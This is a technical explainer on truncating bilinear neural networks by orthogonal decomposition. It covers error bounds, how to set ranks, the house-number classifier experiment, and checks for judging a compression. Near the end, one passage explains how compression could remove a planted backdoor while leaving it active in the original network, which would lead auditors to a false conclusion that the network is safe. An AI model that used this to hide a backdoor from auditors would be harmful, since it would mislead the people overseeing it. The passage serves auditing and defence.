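ODT uses the layer-wise norm, so it can rank directions highly even when their contributions to the output cancel. An example is the earlier network whose two terms cancel for every input. Its first layer computes y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂² and y₃ = x₁x₂, and its second computes

```
z = y₁y₂ − y₃²
```

The table of y₃ has norm 1/√2 and the others have norm 1, so in orthonormal coordinates the output is q₁q₂ − ½q₃². Its symmetric matrix has entries of ½ linking q₁ to q₂ and a diagonal entry of −½ for q₃. All three singular values are therefore ½, so ranking them does not show that the whole bond is unnecessary.

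A network could compute a simple function in a roundabout way and still need wide bonds, so the number of directions that ODT keeps at a given accuracy doesn't measure how complicated the function is. Keeping these directions may help an analyst who wants to know how the network arrives at its output, since y₁, y₂ and y₃ are intermediate results. But the network that ODT produces can be much larger than the smallest equivalent one.

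### Orthogonal directions

Singular vectors are always orthogonal, while the quantities that a network uses may overlap. Suppose the first layer computes

```
a = x₁²
b = 0.6 x₁² + 0.8 x₂²
```

and the output is a² + b². The tables of a and b both have norm 1, and their inner product is 0.6. ODT does not return a and b. Its two directions are their sum and their difference, each scaled to norm 1:

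```
s = (a + b)/√3.2        singular value 1.6
d = (a − b)/√0.8        singular value 0.4

a² + b² = 1.6 s² + 0.4 d²
```

The sum and difference describe the output correctly and are the right basis for truncation, but they would be harder to interpret than a and b if a and b had clear meanings, such as two similar strokes in an image. The more two quantities overlap, the larger the singular value of their sum and the smaller that of their difference, so truncation tends to merge similar quantities into one.

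Orthogonality also limits the number of directions to the width of the bond. The sparse autoencoders in earlier experiments have no such limit, and people often train them to find many more features than the layer has dimensions. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, ODT can find the space they occupy but not the individual features.

The directions in the truncated network do not have to be orthogonal, because any invertible change of coordinates on a bond leaves the function the same. The analyst can use ODT's singular vectors to decide which space to keep, then choose different coordinates within that space. The singular values do not help with choosing these coordinates, so the analyst needs another criterion.

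### Dense connections

Connections between layers can be dense even when each bond has few directions. With 16 directions on every bond, each output of a layer can depend on all 136 pairs of inputs. Each member of a pair can depend on another 136 pairs in the layer below, so describing one output in terms of earlier layers quickly becomes lengthy. Dooms and colleagues found mostly sparse connections in the first two layers of their classifier and denser ones in the last. They expect deeper models to be harder to interpret in full, because they may contain complicated interactions across many layers. In a 2026 online discussion, one of the researchers behind tensor similarity said that narrowing reduces the number of nodes in the network's diagram, but dense connections between layers still make later features difficult to explain through earlier ones.

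Sometimes the connections are dense only because of the choice of coordinates. Let the output be q₁q₂, where q₁ and q₂ have orthogonal tables of norm 1. Both singular values are ½, so any rotation of the two directions is equally valid. An eigenvalue program might return s = (q₁ + q₂)/√2 and d = (q₁ − q₂)/√2, which would make the output ½s² − ½d². This form has two connections, while q₁q₂ has only one.

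One remedy is to rotate the directions on each bond after truncation, searching for the rotation that leaves the fewest large coefficients. Rotating doesn't reduce accuracy, because the retained space stays the same. But it mixes the singular values, so the directions are no longer ordered by importance, and truncation has to happen first. The search also has to consider both layers together, since a rotation that simplifies how the upper layer reads the bond may complicate how the lower layer writes to it. In the last example, if q₁ = x₁² and q₂ = x₂², the original coordinates are simpler for both layers, but a trained network may require a compromise. The same researcher suggested this remedy and noted its main limitation, that the rotated directions are still orthogonal.

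### Decomposing the layers into blocks

Other proposals drop orthogonality and decompose the small interaction tensors that remain after truncation. The canonical polyadic decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of outer products of vectors that need not be orthogonal, and it can recover overlapping quantities when there is enough information. In the example with a and b, a single output a² + b² is not enough, because rotating a and b into each other gives other pairs with the same sum of squares. With a second output, 2a² + b², a and b are the only two directions, up to scale, in which neither output has a cross term, so any orthogonal pair leaves a cross term in at least one output.

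Computing this decomposition is still hard in general, but truncation makes the problem much smaller. A tensor with 16 directions on each side has 4,096 entries, compared with 16.8 million at width 256.

A sum of single products can also divide up things that belong together. The quantity x₁² + x₂² measures the squared distance from the origin in a plane, and it equals u₁² + u₂² for any rotated pair of coordinates u₁ and u₂. Interpreting x₁² and x₂² separately would give meaning to an arbitrary choice of axes. A block decomposition treats the plane as one unit:

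```
B[k,i,j] = sum over blocks b of  c_b[k] M_b[i,j]
```

Each block has one output direction c_b and a low-rank symmetric matrix M_b. If every M_b has rank one, this reduces to the canonical polyadic decomposition. For x₁² + x₂², a single block of rank two is enough. The researcher who commented on dense connections favours this form because, in their view, products contributing to the same output direction should count as one component. However, they also describe finding a decomposition with meaningful parts as a struggle.

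*A gentle introduction to tensor networks* describes a more general version in which every block is a small Tucker decomposition. A Tucker decomposition projects each index of a tensor onto a few directions and stores all the interactions between them in a small core tensor. One large Tucker block, which is the form a layer has after ODT, gives a few directions with complicated interactions, while many blocks of size one give many simple interactions. Intermediate blocks of size two or three save terms when the interactions involve two or three directions at once.

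The same tutorial shows that blocks are a special case of sparsity. An ordinary canonical polyadic decomposition whose matrices are built from 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal equals a sum of half as many blocks of size two. More generally, if the matrices are sparse, each interaction involves only a small group of directions. When a group has two directions, an analyst can plot the resulting quadratic, whose level curves are conic sections such as circles.

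Searches for sparse rotations or blocks are less reliable than ODT because they can stop at a local optimum and return different answers from different starting points. ODT uses the singular value decomposition, which always exists and which standard software computes reliably, and the singular values give the exact weight of each direction at a cut. Running ODT first is therefore sensible, because the search then works on a small network, and the analyst can compute exactly how far that network is from the original.

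## Setting the ranks and sharing out the error

ODT ranks the directions on every bond but does not determine how many to keep. The singular values at a bond give the exact error of a single cut, but truncating the network makes many cuts, because most bonds occur in many copies. The combined squared error of these cuts is at most the discarded weight summed over all copies. The number of copies doubles with each layer towards the input, so cuts near the input of a deep network must be very small to keep this bound small.

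### Adding up the cuts

Let T be the network's layer-wise symmetrised tensor. Truncating one copy of a bond applies an orthogonal projection P to T, which keeps only the part of T in the chosen directions. The squared norm of the removed part, T − PT, equals the discarded weight at that bond.

Truncating the whole network applies one projection for every copy of every bond. Call the last one applied P₁, and let Q stand for all the others. The total error splits into two parts:

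```
T − P₁QT = (T − P₁T) + P₁(T − QT)
```

The parts are orthogonal, because P₁ maps the left one to zero and leaves the right one unchanged. Their squared norms therefore add. A projection never lengthens anything, so

```
‖T − P₁QT‖² ≤ ‖T − P₁T‖² + ‖T − QT‖²
```

The same step then applies to each projection inside Q in turn, until only single cuts remain. Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, state the resulting bound for general trees, and Dooms and colleagues apply it to bilinear stacks. The discarded weights must all be calculated from the original tensor, as they are in ODT.

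The bond between the last layer and the output matrix occurs once, the bond below that layer twice, the next one four times, and so on down to the bond between the embedding and the first layer. If wⱼ is the discarded weight at the bond j levels below the top one, and T' is the truncated tensor, then

```
‖T − T'‖² ≤ w₀ + 2w₁ + 4w₂ + … + 2^depth · w_depth
```

The sum has 2^(depth+1) − 1 copies, or 15 for three layers. T' has a reduced rank at every bond, so by the Eckart–Young theorem its squared error is at least the largest single wⱼ.

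The two-layer example from the previous section, z = 0.1x₁²x₂² + x₁⁴, shows how the count works. Its squared norm is 1.0025, of which the term 0.1x₁²x₂² contributes 0.0025. Suppose the analyst drops y₁ = 10x₁x₂ from the middle bond and x₂ from the input bond. Each of the two copies of the middle bond discards 0.0025. The term fills four entries of the tensor, and x₂ stands at any given position in two of them, so each of the four copies of the input bond discards 0.00125. The total is

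```
2 · 0.0025 + 4 · 0.00125 = 0.01
```

which limits the error to about 10% of the norm. The true error is still the 5% found earlier. The bound is too high here because all six cuts remove the same term.

### What an equal split demands

The simplest way to guarantee a relative error ε is to allow every copy the same discarded weight, as Grelier and colleagues do. Each copy may then discard up to ε²/(2^(depth+1) − 1) of the squared norm. For a relative error of 5%, ε² is 0.0025.

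| Layers | Copies of bonds | Allowed discarded weight per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 15 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 127 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 8,191 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 24 | 33,554,431 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

So although the tree format avoids exponential growth in storage, the tolerance must shrink exponentially with the number of layers. At 12 layers the allowed weight is barely above the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, and at 24 layers it is far below that error, so the calculation needs 64-bit numbers.

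How much this matters depends on how fast the singular values fall. If keeping one more direction halves the discarded weight, each extra layer adds about one direction per bond, and 24 layers require only 34 per bond. If the discarded weight falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of directions kept, each extra layer doubles the required k. Twelve layers would then require more than three million directions per bond, so the bound would allow almost no truncation of a real network.

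An analyst can also leave the lower bonds at full width. Truncating only the four bonds nearest the output involves 15 copies, no matter how many layers are below them.

### Giving every bond an equal share

An equal split per copy spends the budget oddly. Half of it goes to the input bond, because half of all copies are there, and in a 12-layer network the output bond gets 1/8,191 of it. It is usually better to give each of the depth + 1 bonds the same share and divide that share among its copies. Tolerances are then loose near the output and tight near the input. For the same total error of 5%, they are:

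| Layers | Per copy, output bond | Per copy, input bond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 12 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 24 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹² |

At 12 layers, ten of the 13 bonds get a looser tolerance than under the equal split per copy. The output bond's tolerance is about 630 times looser, while the input bond's is only 6.5 times tighter.

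If the discarded weight falls exponentially at the same rate on every bond, giving each bond an equal share of the error minimises the total number of directions kept. At the optimum, adding one more direction must reduce the error bound by the same amount on every bond. Under exponential decay, that reduction is a fixed fraction of the bond's current contribution, so all contributions must be equal. For example, if each direction halves the discarded weight, a 12-layer network keeps 22 directions on each of its 13 bonds under the split per copy, for a total of 286. With equal shares per bond, it keeps 13 at the output, rising to 25 at the input, for a total of 247.

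Real spectra differ from bond to bond, and the analyst need not fix each bond's share of the error beforehand. Dropping a direction with singular value σ from a bond with 2ʲ copies adds 2ʲσ² to the bound. The analyst can calculate this increase for every direction in the network and drop those with the smallest increases first, stopping before the total exceeds the budget. No other choice within the same budget removes more directions.

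Leys, Meerbergen and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition*, also divide the tolerance equally between the levels of the tree and pass on any tolerance a bond leaves unused. They work on tensors stored in full, starting at the root, and calculate each cut from the tensor already truncated by earlier cuts. An analyst could do the same with a bilinear stack by rerunning ODT after truncating each bond. The remaining bonds may then need fewer directions, because Leys and colleagues prove that a cut never increases the singular values at any other bond.

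The guarantee is weaker because the errors of different levels need no longer be orthogonal, so the bound adds their norms instead of their squared norms. With eight input copies and one output, the error can be up to 6.2 times that of the best approximation with the same ranks, compared with 3.6 times for the standard order from the leaves up. In all the reported experiments, the squared error still never exceeded the sum of the squared discarded singular values.

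### A correction to the published condition

Dooms and colleagues state the equal split with the Frobenius norm of each bond's Gram matrix, which is H in the notation of the previous section. If H' is the truncated matrix, their condition reads

```
‖H‖² − ‖H'‖²  ≤  ε² ‖H‖² / (2^(depth+1) − 1)
```

The eigenvalues of H are already squared singular values. Its squared Frobenius norm squares them again, so this condition compares sums of fourth powers, and the error bound does not follow from it. Grelier and colleagues, whose proof Dooms and colleagues follow, use squares. The trace of H is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the correct version is

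```
tr H − tr H'  ≤  ε² tr H / (2^(depth+1) − 1)
```

The printed formula would be correct if H were the flattened tensor itself, so this is probably a notation error. It matters to anyone who implements the condition as printed, because raising small singular values to the fourth power makes a long tail of them look negligible.

Suppose the squared singular values at a bond are a single 1 and a thousand values of 0.01. They sum to 11, and the small ones contribute 10, or 91% of the squared norm. The sum of their squares is 1.1, and the small ones contribute only 0.1, or 9%. In a one-layer network, with three copies of bonds, the printed condition would therefore allow all thousand to be discarded at an error tolerance of about 52%, but the true error would be at least 95%.

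The printed condition is never stricter than the correct one, since squaring always shifts weight towards the large values that the analyst keeps.

### How close the result is to the best

The bound also limits how much worse the truncated network can be than the best possible one with the same ranks. Any competitor has the same limited rank at every bond, so its squared error is at least the discarded weight there. The sum over all copies is therefore at most 2^(depth+1) − 1 times the competitor's squared error. Taking the square root gives

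```
error  ≤  √(2^(depth+1) − 1) · (smallest possible error)
```

The factor is 3.9 for 3 layers, 91 for 12 and 5,793 for 24. The competitor may use different weights in each copy of a layer, so the guarantee also covers the best bilinear stack of the chosen widths.

With a single output the factor is slightly smaller, because the top bond doesn't need to be truncated and the two copies below the last layer divide the tensor in the same place, so they count once. For d input copies, the factor is then √(2d − 3), which *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* gives for a balanced tree. A chain with the same number of input copies has fewer bonds to truncate, so its factor is √(d − 1).

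These are worst cases, but they can occur. Fahrbach and Ghadiri (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Approximation Guarantee of Higher-Order Singular Value Decomposition*, study truncation at the inputs alone, where N input copies give a factor of N in the squared error. The worst example they found in earlier literature, for N = 3, had a ratio of only 1.4. They constructed symmetric tensors whose ratio comes as close to N as one likes. Their construction for N = 4 corresponds to a two-layer bilinear network:

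```
y₁ = x₁²      y₂ = x₂x₃      y₃ = x₃²

z = 1.1 y₁² + 4 y₂y₃  =  1.1 x₁⁴ + 4 x₂x₃³
```

The second term gives the tensor four entries equal to 1, each with x₂ at one position and x₃ at the other three. At each input copy, the squared singular values are therefore 1.21 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 3 for x₃.

An analyst who can keep only two directions drops x₂, which has the smallest value. But every part of 4x₂x₃³ contains x₂, so the whole term disappears and the squared error is 4. This equals the bound, because the discarded weight is 1 at each of the four copies. Dropping x₁ instead would have given a squared error of only 1.21.

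The same worst case can occur with adaptive methods. Fahrbach and Ghadiri built a more elaborate tensor on which it occurs when one recalculates the singular values after each cut, and also when one then improves the result by alternating least squares. Their proof does not cover trees with several levels of cuts. The best general bounds known for those trees still come from sequences of singular value decompositions like the ones here, according to *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a collection of open questions from a Simons workshop.

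### Why early cuts compound

For some networks, the exponentially small tolerances are close to what is needed, and not just an artefact of the proof. The whole-network singular values account for everything the later layers do to one copy of a bond, but not for the same cut being made in every other copy. This matters because the later layers multiply the copies together.

Take a 12-layer network whose first layer computes

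```
y = √0.99 · x₁² + 0.1 x₂²
```

and whose other 11 layers each square the result, giving y²⁰⁴⁸. Dropping x₂ removes 1% of the squared norm of y. As with tensor similarity, every later layer squares the surviving share, so only about one part in a billion remains. To hold the final error to 5%, the cut could remove at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of the squared norm of y. The equal split per copy allows 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is too strict by a factor of only four.

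Networks with residual connections can be just as sensitive, for a different reason. Suppose a 12-layer stack with a constant coordinate passes one input x to its output. Its tensor has 4,096 input positions, and every non-zero entry has x at one of them and the constant at the rest. Symmetrisation spreads these entries evenly across the positions, so x carries only 1/4,096 (0.024%) of the squared norm at any one copy of the input bond. A rule that keeps 99.9% of the weight on every bond would drop x, and the output would be zero for every input. The bound correctly allows for this failure, since losing 1/4,096 at each of 4,096 copies adds up to the whole squared norm.

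The second case is more worrying in practice because fixed percentages are a natural way to truncate, and in a deep residual stack they remove the low-degree terms that the network may rely on most.

### Multiplying fidelities

Physicists who simulate quantum computers face the same accumulation, and usually estimate it with a product instead of a sum. Zhou, Stoudenmire and Waintal (2020), in *What limits the simulation of quantum computers?*, stored the state of the machine as a chain and cut the bond between two quantum bits back to a fixed dimension after every operation on them. They call the share of the squared norm that survives a cut its fidelity. The overall fidelity is the squared overlap between the simulated state and the exact one, and they estimate it as

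```
overall fidelity  ≈  f₁ · f₂ · f₃ ⋯
```

For 20 quantum bits, where the exact state could also be calculated, the estimate matched the true value almost perfectly. For 60 quantum bits, the estimate could not be checked directly, but a laptop simulation with a bond dimension of 64 kept the average fidelity per operation above 99%.

The product rests on the assumption that the ways each new error cancels or reinforces earlier ones average out. Zhou and colleagues argue that this happens in a scrambled quantum state because these effects have random signs. Without the assumption, they prove only that the overall fidelity is at least 1 minus twice the sum of the square roots of the losses. For 100 cuts that each lose 0.01%, the product gives 0.99, while the proven lower bound is below zero.

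For a bilinear stack, the corresponding estimate of the surviving share is

```
(1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)²(1 − w₂)⁴ ⋯
```

with each w measured relative to the squared norm. It never drops below zero, so it remains meaningful when the sum exceeds 1. But the copies of a layer are identical, and so are their errors, which makes random signs a poor assumption. In a six-layer version of the squaring network, the estimate is 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.53 and the true share is 0.99³² = 0.72. In the residual example, the input bond alone gives (1 − 1/4,096)⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 0.37, although nothing survives. The product can therefore err in either direction, and serves only as a rough guide.

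*An entanglement-aware quantum computer simulation algorithm* (2023) describes a method that divides the allowed error among the cuts by deriving a target for each one from the required final fidelity. The number of singular values kept is a whole number, so each cut loses a little less than its target allows. Updating the later targets after every cut uses up the difference and brings the final fidelity closer to the one requested.

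### Choosing the ranks

Bilinear stacks have an advantage over large quantum simulations here, because the exact network remains available. The Gram recursion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gives the true tensor error of any truncated version, so the bound need only provide a starting point. The analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Run ODT, or the version that keeps L, R and D separate, in 64-bit arithmetic, and store the singular values and directions of every bond.
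2. Choose a total error ε, multiply each squared singular value by its bond's number of copies, and drop the cheapest directions until their prices add up to ε²‖T‖².
3. Build the truncated network and calculate its true error with the Gram recursion. Since ‖T‖² is already known, this takes two runs, one for ‖T'‖² and one for ⟨T, T'⟩.
4. If the true error is below ε, raise the budget in step 2 and repeat from there until the error reaches the target.

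When the analyst cuts only one bond, in all its copies, the error is orthogonal to what remains, so its squared norm is ‖T‖² − ‖T'‖². This formula can fail with cuts at several levels, so the inner product in step 3 is necessary.

Repeating the steps with a different budget requires no new decomposition, because all directions come from the original network. For 12 layers with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, the two recursions in step 3 take about a tenth of a second at the speed assumed earlier, so trying dozens of budgets is practical. With the data-weighted norm, the steps are the same but use the data-weighted recursion throughout.

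Once the ranks are fixed, multiplying the truncated network's output matrix by ⟨T, T'⟩/‖T'‖² brings the network as close to the original as rescaling can, without increasing the ranks. The relative error is then √(1 − s²), where s is the tensor similarity between the two networks, so an error of 5% corresponds to a similarity of 0.9987.

The true error can also show that the budget was poorly allocated. In the example with 1.1x₁⁴ + 4x₂x₃³, the true error equals the bound, so raising the budget would not help, but exchanging x₁ for x₂ cuts the squared error by more than two thirds. Both choices are therefore worth testing when two directions on a bond have similar singular values. If the last few directions dropped near the input account for most of the error, restoring them and cutting further near the output may give a smaller network with the same accuracy.

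## What compression has shown in trained networks

The methods described so far apply to any stack of bilinear layers, but they produce a small network only if the trained weights make little use of most directions. Dooms and colleagues tested this in 2025 on their three-layer house-number classifier and removed most of its dimensions without losing accuracy. However, the classifier's first two layers were nearly linear, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that depend on high-degree terms.

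### The house-number experiment

The team trained the classifier for 20 passes over SVHN's standard and extra training images, with a little random noise added. They also trained versions with other depths, and conventional ReLU networks for comparison.

| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The bilinear networks are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU networks. At three layers, they make about 15% more errors. More passes over the same images also helped the ReLU networks but did not always help the bilinear ones. The online tutorial by CompInterp, the project behind this work, describes the same weakness in other settings with little training data.

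A linear classifier reached only 23%, slightly better than answering 1 for every image. One likely reason is that some house numbers are light on a dark background and others are dark on a light one. A linear template that responds positively to the first kind responds negatively to the second, but its square responds equally to both. A single layer of multiplications is therefore enough to produce most of the improvement.

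The team then ran ODT, which ranks the directions on each bond by their effect on the whole network. Removing about 70% of all dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly.

Part of this saving needs no learned structure. The network has four bonds with about 256 dimensions each. The last bond feeds only ten outputs, so at most ten directions on it can affect the result, even in an untrained network. The other 246 make up about 24% of all dimensions. A 70% cut that removes these first still removes about 61% of the dimensions on the other three bonds.

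A 90% cut also makes the explicit polynomial small enough to write out. The cut leaves about 100 dimensions, and if 26 of them are on the input bond, the degree-8 polynomial for one digit has 13.9 million coefficients and takes 56 MB, compared with 2.1 PB for the original. After a 70% cut spread evenly across the bonds, which leaves 77 dimensions at the input, the polynomial would still take 174 GB. An analyst who wants to write out this network therefore has to accept the small loss of accuracy from the 90% cut.

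### Effective bond dimension

Counting the non-zero singular values says little about a trained network, because hardly any are exactly zero. The effective dimension mentioned earlier avoids this problem. Dooms and colleagues call their version L₂ but do not print a formula. A standard measure of this kind is

```
(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)
```

This equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For the individual bonds, the team's values are:

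| Bond | Layer by layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output matrix | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The network as a whole needs few directions, but no layer looks low-rank when decomposed on its own. The last row overstates this difference because the whole-network value there cannot exceed ten. Any repeat of the comparison should also use the same formula for both methods, since squared singular values give a smaller answer than unsquared ones for the same bond.

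The value of 2.1 at the input does not mean that the classifier looks at only two patterns in an image. Suppose a three-layer stack computes ten linear functions of its input, each using a different direction with equal weight. Every term in its tensor has one real input and seven copies of the constant. At any one input position, the constant therefore holds 7/8 of the squared norm and the ten directions share the remaining 1/8. By the formula above, the effective dimension is

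```
1 / ((7/8)² + 10 · (1/80)²) = 1.3
```

even though the network needs all ten directions. Dooms and colleagues accordingly treat a value below 2 as a sign that a layer is fully linear and uses only the constant on one side of each product.

Leaving out the constant, they found an effective dimension of about 14 for all layers, which is a better guide to how many image patterns the classifier uses. They believe it reflects the intrinsic dimension of the dataset, meaning the number of independent ways the images vary. The number of classes could also explain it, because ten digits need about ten output directions, and nearly linear layers would pass a space of similar size back to the input. Training on only five digits would help separate the two explanations, because the effective dimension should fall sharply if it depends mainly on the classes.

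The team trained with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. This tends to favour low rank in networks that multiply matrices together, so the same architecture might have wider bonds with less weight decay.

### Two nearly linear layers

The first two layers mostly add up patterns from the layer below, since interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of their interaction matrices. The third layer's matrices are denser and contain most of the products between patterns.

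If the first two layers were exactly linear, the network would compute a polynomial of degree 2, and one bilinear layer with enough products could replace all three. The accuracies are consistent with this, since a single layer reaches 83.8% and the next two add only 1.6 points.

This also makes ODT's advantage over layer-by-layer decomposition less surprising. A product of ordinary matrices can have low rank even when every factor has full rank, and decomposing the product reveals the low rank. ODT does the same for bilinear layers, but the structure it found here is mostly linear.

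The remaining 10% of the norm could still account for more than 10% of the output on some images, because the norm gives high-degree terms less weight than their outputs would suggest (see the section on error measures). The scaling test described earlier can check this by using nine scaled copies of an image to separate the contributions of degrees 0 to 8. If terms above degree 2 contribute little on most images, the network is effectively quadratic on its data.

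A task that requires high degree would test the method better. For example, one could train a three-layer stack to output the product of eight inputs, each 1 or −1. The simplest solution multiplies the inputs in pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs, and so on. From the input up, its bonds need eight, four and two directions, all equally important within a bond. Removing any one input direction removes the entire output, since every term contains all eight inputs. A correct method should recover these ranks and compress no further. The house-number classifier cannot provide such a test because nobody knows its correct ranks.

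### The dip in the loss

Dooms and colleagues suggest one explanation for why the loss dips at around 90% removal and then rises sharply. The network may have a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations. Removing part of the tail may upset the balance among the remaining correlations, while removing all of it lowers the loss. The loss rises again when the cuts reach the core.

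Overconfidence is another possible cause. Truncation reduces the norm of the tensor and probably shrinks the logits, which makes predictions less confident. This can lower the loss without correcting any mistakes. In a two-class problem, a classifier that is right 85% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.70. If it gave the same answers a probability of 90%, its loss would be 0.43.

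An analyst can test this by multiplying the logits at each rank by the single number that minimises the loss on images set aside for this fit. If the dip disappears, confidence was the cause. If it remains, the analyst can compare the training and test losses, since removing accidental correlations should raise the training loss and lower the test loss.

Until someone runs these checks, the dip is not good evidence that truncation separates real patterns from accidental ones. Accuracy had already begun to fall slightly by that point, so the truncated network was not better in every respect.

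### Tracing digits back to pixels

Because the first two layers are nearly linear, it is easy to draw what the third layer responds to. The team combined the third layer with the output matrix and computed the eigenvectors of each digit's interaction matrix. They then traced these back to the pixels through the linear parts of the first two layers. The leading eigenvector for each digit looks like a typical example of that digit.

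For the digits 2, 5 and 8, the second positive eigenvector usually shows the digit's most prominent stroke, with a striped pattern that can match the stroke at several positions. Negative eigenvectors tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into another. For a 5, one negative eigenvector shows a stroke that closes the gap at the top, which would make the digit look like a 9.

The team also used these features to explain the prediction for a 3 that resembled a 9. A feature for the digit 9 had the largest positive effect, but many small negative features counted against 9, and the network narrowly favored 3. Listing only the few largest features would have given the wrong answer. Low rank helps limit the number of features, but a single prediction can still depend on many of them.

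These pictures are plausible, but they leave out whatever the first two layers do beyond linear sums. A direct check would compare each traced picture's response with the true value along its eigenvector's direction at the third layer, across many images. A low correlation would mean the picture describes the feature poorly, even if it looks like a digit.

### What has followed since

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or published a whole-network truncation of a deeper stack. Dooms and colleagues trained a four-layer classifier but decomposed the three-layer one. Their project page, CompInterp (2025), describes work on extending the methods to convolutional networks and transformers. Its publication list, which runs to May 2026, contains no compression results for either. The tutorial states that the whole-network method strongly outperforms layer-by-layer decomposition in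 practice, but its chapter on experiments contains only headings.

The group's newer experiments, in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), instead train small quadratic networks on the activations of ordinary language models. The aim is to find curved or multi-dimensional structures that a standard sparse autoencoder would split into separate features. The resulting quadratic forms can be studied from their weights, but finding them requires activations, and the method does not compress the language model.

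*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the single-layer analysis to convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. It replaces the ReLU layers in a game-playing agent with bilinear ones, writes the products of two filters as a matrix, and decomposes that matrix into orthogonal "eigenfilters". This shows how to adapt the interaction matrix to images, but not how to rank directions across a deep network.

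Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues released their code for comparing tensors. The code and trained models from *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* are also public, including language models with about 500 million parameters. Those models normalise the queries and keys in their attention layers, and Riggs acknowledges that this part is not a tensor network, so ODT would need changes before it could run on a whole model. In the discussion under the post, Riggs guessed that only four or five people work on this full time.

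Progress on language models has been slow even without compression. The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter models said in 2026 that they could not yet interpret a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and that toy algorithmic tasks were still difficult. They had earlier proposed working with invented languages whose rules are known in advance. In an early two-layer attention model trained on such a language, the weights clearly showed which verb tends to follow each name. Some rules were harder to spot because two negative weights multiplied to give a positive effect.

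In their survey of August 2026, Tarasov and colleagues divide tensor methods for language models into seven stages, from tokenisation to interpretability. They rank interpretability as the second least developed, after tokenisation, and find only three substantial works on it. None of them compresses a deep bilinear stack. The three are the single-layer analysis by Pearce and colleagues; PolySAE, which adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder; and TensorLens, which describes a conventional transformer separately for each input.

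Compression of conventional language models is much more advanced, but its results don't suggest that 70% cuts will be easy. LatentLLM, one of the methods in the survey, compresses groups of weight matrices using sample activations. On a model with 6.7 billion parameters, removing about 10% of the parameters raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 1%, while removing about 40% raised it by 54%. CompactifAI kept 97% of a 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark performance with about 70% fewer parameters, but only after retraining. Tarasov and colleagues warn that the methods were tested on different models and benchmarks, so these figures are only a rough guide. Retraining also makes a result less useful for interpretation, because the compressed network may have learned a new way to do the task.

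Even a successfully compressed network may not be easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues argue that a simpler description improves an explanation only if the simplification outweighs any added difficulty in interpreting its parts. For example, replacing many simple features with a few complicated ones could make the explanation harder to understand. They expect tensor networks to help automate the search for good descriptions, and the early results they cite include the house-number experiment, so the case for larger models still depends heavily on one small classifier.

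### How to judge a compression

Since the evidence is so limited, an analyst should test each new compression before drawing conclusions from it.

| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and loss at every rank | Accuracy falls with the first few cuts, or accuracy and loss disagree without explanation |
| Agreement with the original network | Accuracy stays the same but many individual answers change |
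| Layer-by-layer truncation | It needs no more directions than the whole-network method |
| Random directions | They preserve the output almost as well as the chosen ones |
| Unusual inputs | The two networks diverge, or a known hidden behaviour disappears |
| Other training seeds | The required ranks or the retained patterns change greatly |

Accuracy alone can hide a large change. Two classifiers that are each right 85% of the time can disagree on up to 30% of images if they misclassify different ones. An analyst who wants to explain the original network should therefore use its own answers as the reference, including the wrong ones. It is also best to plot the tensor error alongside accuracy, because a large error where accuracy is still level means the test images do not exercise the part that truncation removed.

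For a fair comparison, every method should keep the same number of directions on each bond. At the output bond, all should keep the ten directions that the classes require, since a random choice would otherwise fail for a trivial reason. Random directions should also include the constant, because losing it removes all the lower-degree terms. Keeping the directions along which activations vary most on real images is a stronger baseline than layer-by-layer or random truncation. If it works as well as the whole-network ranking, the ranking has no practical advantage on familiar data, though it may still have one on other inputs.

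Noise and images with inverted brightness are simple unusual inputs to start with. The analyst can also search for the worst case by repeatedly adjusting an input, while keeping its length fixed, to increase the difference between the two networks' outputs. The search may miss the true maximum, so finding no large difference does not prove that none exists.

A network with a planted backdoor provides a more definite test. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues showed that a network's mechanism can change while its clean accuracy stays level, and compression could similarly remove the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. An auditor reading the compressed weights would then wrongly conclude that the original network is safe, even though the trigger still works in it. This is a particular risk when compression error is measured on ordinary data, in which the trigger never appears.

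Dooms and colleagues report a single three-layer network in detail, so repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show whether the result depends on that one training run. With SVHN's 26,032 test images, an accuracy of 85% has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, and differences between seeds add to this. It therefore takes several runs to tell whether a small change in accuracy or a small irregularity in the loss is more than noise.

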